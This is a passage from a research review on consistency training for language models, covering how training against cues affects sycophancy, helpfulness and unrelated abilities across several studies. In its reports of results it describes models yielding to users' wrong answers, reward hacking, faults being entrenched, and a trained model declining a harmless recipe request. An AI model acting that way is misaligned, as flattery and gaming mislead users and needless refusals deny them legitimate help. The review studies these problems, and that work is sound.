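The measures of helpfulness and stability both depend on the entropy of the words in an answer, which is higher when the answer uses many different words about equally often. An answer counts as helpful if its entropy is high, and two answers to equivalent prompts count as stable if their entropies are close.

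Neither part of the reward depends on what the answer means. "Yes, accept the job" and "No, refuse the job" each contain four different words, so they have the same entropy and get the full reward for stability, although they give opposite advice. A list of random words would get a high reward for helpfulness.

The equivalent prompts weren't paraphrases either. Each pair asked the same question about jobs or investments for a man and for a woman, as in "I am a boy" and "I am a girl". The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and compared the average entropy of its answers:

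| | Men | Women | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, before training | 4.56 | 4.62 | 0.07 |
| Jobs, after training | 4.56 | 4.56 | 0.84 |
| Investments, before training | 4.35 | 4.56 | 0.16 |
| Investments, after training | 4.45 | 4.48 | 0.72 |

The gaps shrank, but they weren't statistically significant to begin with. Of the 51 individual questions the paper also lists, three had a significant gap before training and two did afterwards, which is about what chance alone would produce.

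The abstract of the second version claims only that training reduced variability compared with the original model. The paper's literature review still claims that GRPO works better than earlier fine-tuning and decoding methods. The experiment can't support that stronger claim because it compared the trained model only with the original, and it gives little support to the abstract's weaker claim.

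The study also doesn't show how much helpfulness is lost by making answers consistent, since it measures helpfulness by variety of vocabulary. Some of the differences that the training discourages could be useful. For example, a woman who asks where to take a master's degree in AI might want to hear about scholarships for women.

### Training to ignore cues

Other studies train models to ignore hints at a wanted answer, and these come closer to measuring what a model loses. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two methods at Google DeepMind on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One was the method of Chua and colleagues, which trains a model to give its uncued answer when a cue is present. The other, activation consistency training, matches the model's internal states instead of its words:

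loss = average of ‖*h*(prompt with cue) − *h*₀(prompt without cue)‖²

Here *h* is the internal state at one layer and one token, and *h*₀ is the same state in the model before training. The average covers all layers and the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

The training data were science and reasoning questions in which the user favoured a wrong option. Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally. Chua and colleagues' method didn't lower accuracy on MMLU questions in which the user suggested no answer, and slightly raised it in the two largest Gemma models.

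The researchers also tried DPO, with the model's uncued answer as preferred and its cued answer as rejected. This was extremely effective on the smallest model but did worse than every other method on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Preference tuning can therefore make a model less responsive to cues when the preferred answers in its training data are the uncued ones, which supports the earlier conclusion that the data matter more than the method.

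Irpan and colleagues chose their training settings by combining two scores, resistance to wrong suggestions and accuracy without suggestions. Neither score would drop if a model ignored every suggestion, including correct ones. They acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, and that the training may harm "attention to detail" more than their tests show. Consistency training has also made models better at resisting misuse, but it has sometimes made them refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

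The comparison of four consistency-training methods by Gupta and colleagues, described in the previous section, includes the test that was missing. They measured two drops:

- The harmful drop is the fall in how often a wrong suggestion overturns a correct answer.
- The helpful drop is the fall in how often a correct suggestion fixes a wrong answer.

They count training as selective if the harmful drop is at least 5 percentage points and the helpful drop is no more than half as large. None of the methods came close. On Gemma 2 2B, the helpful drop was 1.10 to 1.32 times the harmful one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio was 1.24 to 1.36 for three methods and 3.55 for Chua and colleagues' method, which barely reduced the influence of wrong suggestions on that model.

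These ratios compare results on different questions, because a correct suggestion can only help where the model was wrong. So Gupta and colleagues also took questions the model got wrong and suggested either the correct option or a different wrong one. When the suggestion came before the options, correct and wrong suggestions lost about the same amount of influence. Accuracy without suggestions fell by at most 5 points on their main test set, so a general benchmark would have shown only a small drop.

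The training data explain part of this result. The user's suggestion was correct for 239 of the 1,213 training questions (about 20%), less often than a random choice among the four options would be (25%). Ignoring the user was therefore close to the best policy in these data. Even when the suggestion was correct, training often taught the model to reject it, because the target was the answer the model gave without the suggestion. For Gemma, that answer disagreed with the correct suggestion in 144 of the 239 cases.

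How far a suggestion should move a model depends on how reliable the user is. Suppose a question has four options, a model gives option B a probability of 30%, and a user suggests B. If the user is right 80% of the time and their errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the probability of B should rise to 84%. If the user is guessing, it should stay at 30%. A model trained to ignore all suggestions would stay at 30% in both cases, as if every user were guessing.

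Gupta and colleagues tried two better-informed targets. One shifted the model's answer towards the suggestion, as if the user were right with a fixed probability. The other used the correct answers to decide which examples to keep or fix. Both preserved more of the influence of correct suggestions but removed less of the influence of wrong ones. On Gemma, the ratio was 1.45 for the first target with the probability set at 80% and 1.06 for the second, compared with 1.26 for the original method.

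Better targets may have failed because the model had so little information about which suggestions were correct. "I believe the answer is B" reads the same whether B is right or wrong. If the model can't answer the question itself and has no information about the user, no training can teach it to follow only the correct suggestions.

A fairer test of selectivity gives the model some evidence to judge. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates feedback that only applies pressure, which a model should resist, from feedback that offers genuine evidence, which it should accept. Methods that made models revise their answers less in response to one kind of feedback often had the same effect with the other, even when the researchers optimised for both resisting pressure and accepting evidence. Both kinds of revision partly use the same neurons and attention heads.

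The researchers also tried to separate yielding to pressure from updating on evidence by steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the model's internal state. If *s* is the direction for yielding and *u* the direction for updating, each of length 1, and their overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) is 0.6, then subtracting *s* also moves the model 0.6 units away from updating on evidence. Subtracting *s* − 0.6*u* instead causes no movement along *u*, and the step is 80% as long. In a preliminary test, removing the overlap made steering modestly more selective, by an amount that depended on the model. Real networks aren't this linear, so removing the overlap doesn't guarantee that the model will still respond to evidence.

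*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds a similar link without any training. Models that more often adopted a user's wrong answer also more often adopted a correct one, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models. The comparison included models instructed or steered against sycophancy. This suggests that such measures often make a model less likely to change its answer without making it better at distinguishing correct suggestions from wrong ones. However, the paper compares existing models, so it can't show that every method must have this effect.

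### Training on the model's own answers

Most of these methods use the model's own answers as targets, so they can also reinforce its faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at UK AISI with 108 models deliberately given various faults. To make a model sycophantic, they fine-tuned it on conversations in which a user proposed a correct answer to a maths problem and the model confirmed it. They then tested it with users whose answers were wrong.

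Across seven kinds of consistency training, only 25% of the 174 runs on sycophantic models made the model less sycophantic. Activation consistency training raised sycophancy by 18.8 points on average. Chua and colleagues' method raised it by 10.0 points, although its results varied too much to rule out chance. But both methods sharply reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

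Africa and Mani explain why Irpan and colleagues found the opposite for sycophancy. The Google DeepMind models usually answered well without a cue, so training them to copy those answers spread good behaviour. The deliberately sycophantic models were often sycophantic without a cue too, so the same training spread the sycophancy. Across the methods tested on Llama 3.1, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in models built on the base version and by almost nothing in those built on the instruct version. Africa and Mani attribute this difference to RLHF, although the instruct version has also had instruction tuning.

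In two of their training examples, the cue contains something that deserves a response. In the first example, one prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In its partner, a user proposes 14, because dividing 56 by 21 leaves a remainder of 14, and asks whether that is right. The training target for this second prompt is the model's reply to the plain question. Even if that reply correctly gives 7, the user doesn't learn from it that they stopped one step too early.

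In the other example, someone asks what to do with a small emergency fund. The partner prompt adds that the user is "willing to take significant risks" for higher returns, and the model learns to answer as if the user hadn't said so. A good adviser might still recommend caution, but would explain why the user's attitude to risk doesn't change the advice. Besides testing for the faults themselves, the study used only benchmarks of knowledge, truthfulness and refusal, which can't detect this kind of loss in helpfulness.

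Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address a different cost, damage to unrelated abilities. In the methods above that train on fixed text, the model imitates answers that it produced before training began. In on-policy training, the model writes a new answer to the prompt with the cue at every step. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same answer after the prompt without the cue, and gives each token a probability. The training signal for a token is

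δ = ln(probability from the model in training) − ln(probability from the frozen copy)

If the cue makes the model write "C" with a probability of 60%, while the frozen copy gives "C" only 10%, then δ is 1.79 and training makes "C" less likely. Where the two agree, δ is zero and the correction doesn't change the token's probability. Training therefore mainly corrects the parts of an answer that the cue has changed.

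Han and colleagues trained three models on 14,222 pairs of questions. Before this training, the models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average. This fell to 11.2% with training on fixed answers and 8.1% with on-policy training. On tests of advanced science, mathematics and following instructions, training on fixed answers lowered the scores of one model, gpt-oss-20b, by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of the original scores.

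The instruction-following test measures one kind of responsiveness, but not whether a model still accepts a correct suggestion. Han and colleagues note that their tests also don't measure the quality of conversation. The evidence therefore suggests only that on-policy training does little harm to general ability.

A separate experiment in the same study shows that consistency training can make a model more responsive to a detail. A user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The frozen copy's prompt includes an added note that children under 24 months shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and the model in training has to match the frozen copy's answers without the note. The model thus learns to respond to the child's age, which it might otherwise have ignored.

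Han and colleagues checked for excessive caution by asking harmless questions on the same subjects. Two of the three models did at least as well as before training, but Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the cherry tomato example, a trained Qwen3 model warned about choking but declined to give the recipe, although the frozen copy had been instructed in the note to answer helpfully and not to refuse. This experiment tests both whether a model reacts to a detail that matters and whether it answers normally when nothing is wrong. The researchers didn't run such a test on the models they had trained to ignore suggestions.

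### Whether the loss is avoidable

The clearest evidence of a trade-off between consistency and helpfulness involves users' suggestions, and it doesn't apply directly to paraphrases. A model that ignores a suggestion can miss useful information, because the suggestion may be right. A neutral paraphrase adds no information to the original question, so a model loses nothing by treating the two alike. The risk of training on paraphrases is that the model will overgeneralise and treat different questions alike. The two kinds of training can also have separate effects, since Chua and colleagues' training against suggestions didn't change sensitivity to paraphrases.

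Some evidence suggests that a model can avoid this danger. In Fierro and colleagues' tests, instruction tuning made LLaMA-7b more sensitive to negation without generally making it less consistent across paraphrases. This resembles the third row of the detection table, though a negation is easier to notice than many differences that matter. None of the three studies that trained models for stable answers reports a comparable test, so Prediction 4 is still largely untested for paraphrases.

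When users suggest answers, much of the loss in helpfulness seems to come from crude training targets. If users are usually wrong in the training data and the model's own earlier answers are the standard, the model isn't trained to recognise when a user is right. Gupta and colleagues cite Qian Wang and others, who used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers when cues were right half the time. The resulting models still performed well when the cue was right. Gupta and colleagues also cite Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, who used preference optimisation to teach models when to accept persuasion. In a benchmark by Yang and Yeung, supervised training on the same targets did not teach this. If these results hold more widely, preference tuning could be part of the remedy, even though it is the hypothesised cause of the problem.

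Even good targets can't remove the trade-off completely. When a prompt gives no sign of whether a suggestion is right, a model can only adjust how much it trusts suggestions in general. Training for consistency across paraphrases has a similar limit, because some paraphrases differ slightly in meaning, like the "can" and "appropriate" versions of Moore and colleagues' censorship question. A model trained to answer both versions the same way would score as more consistent but would miss a distinction that some users intend.
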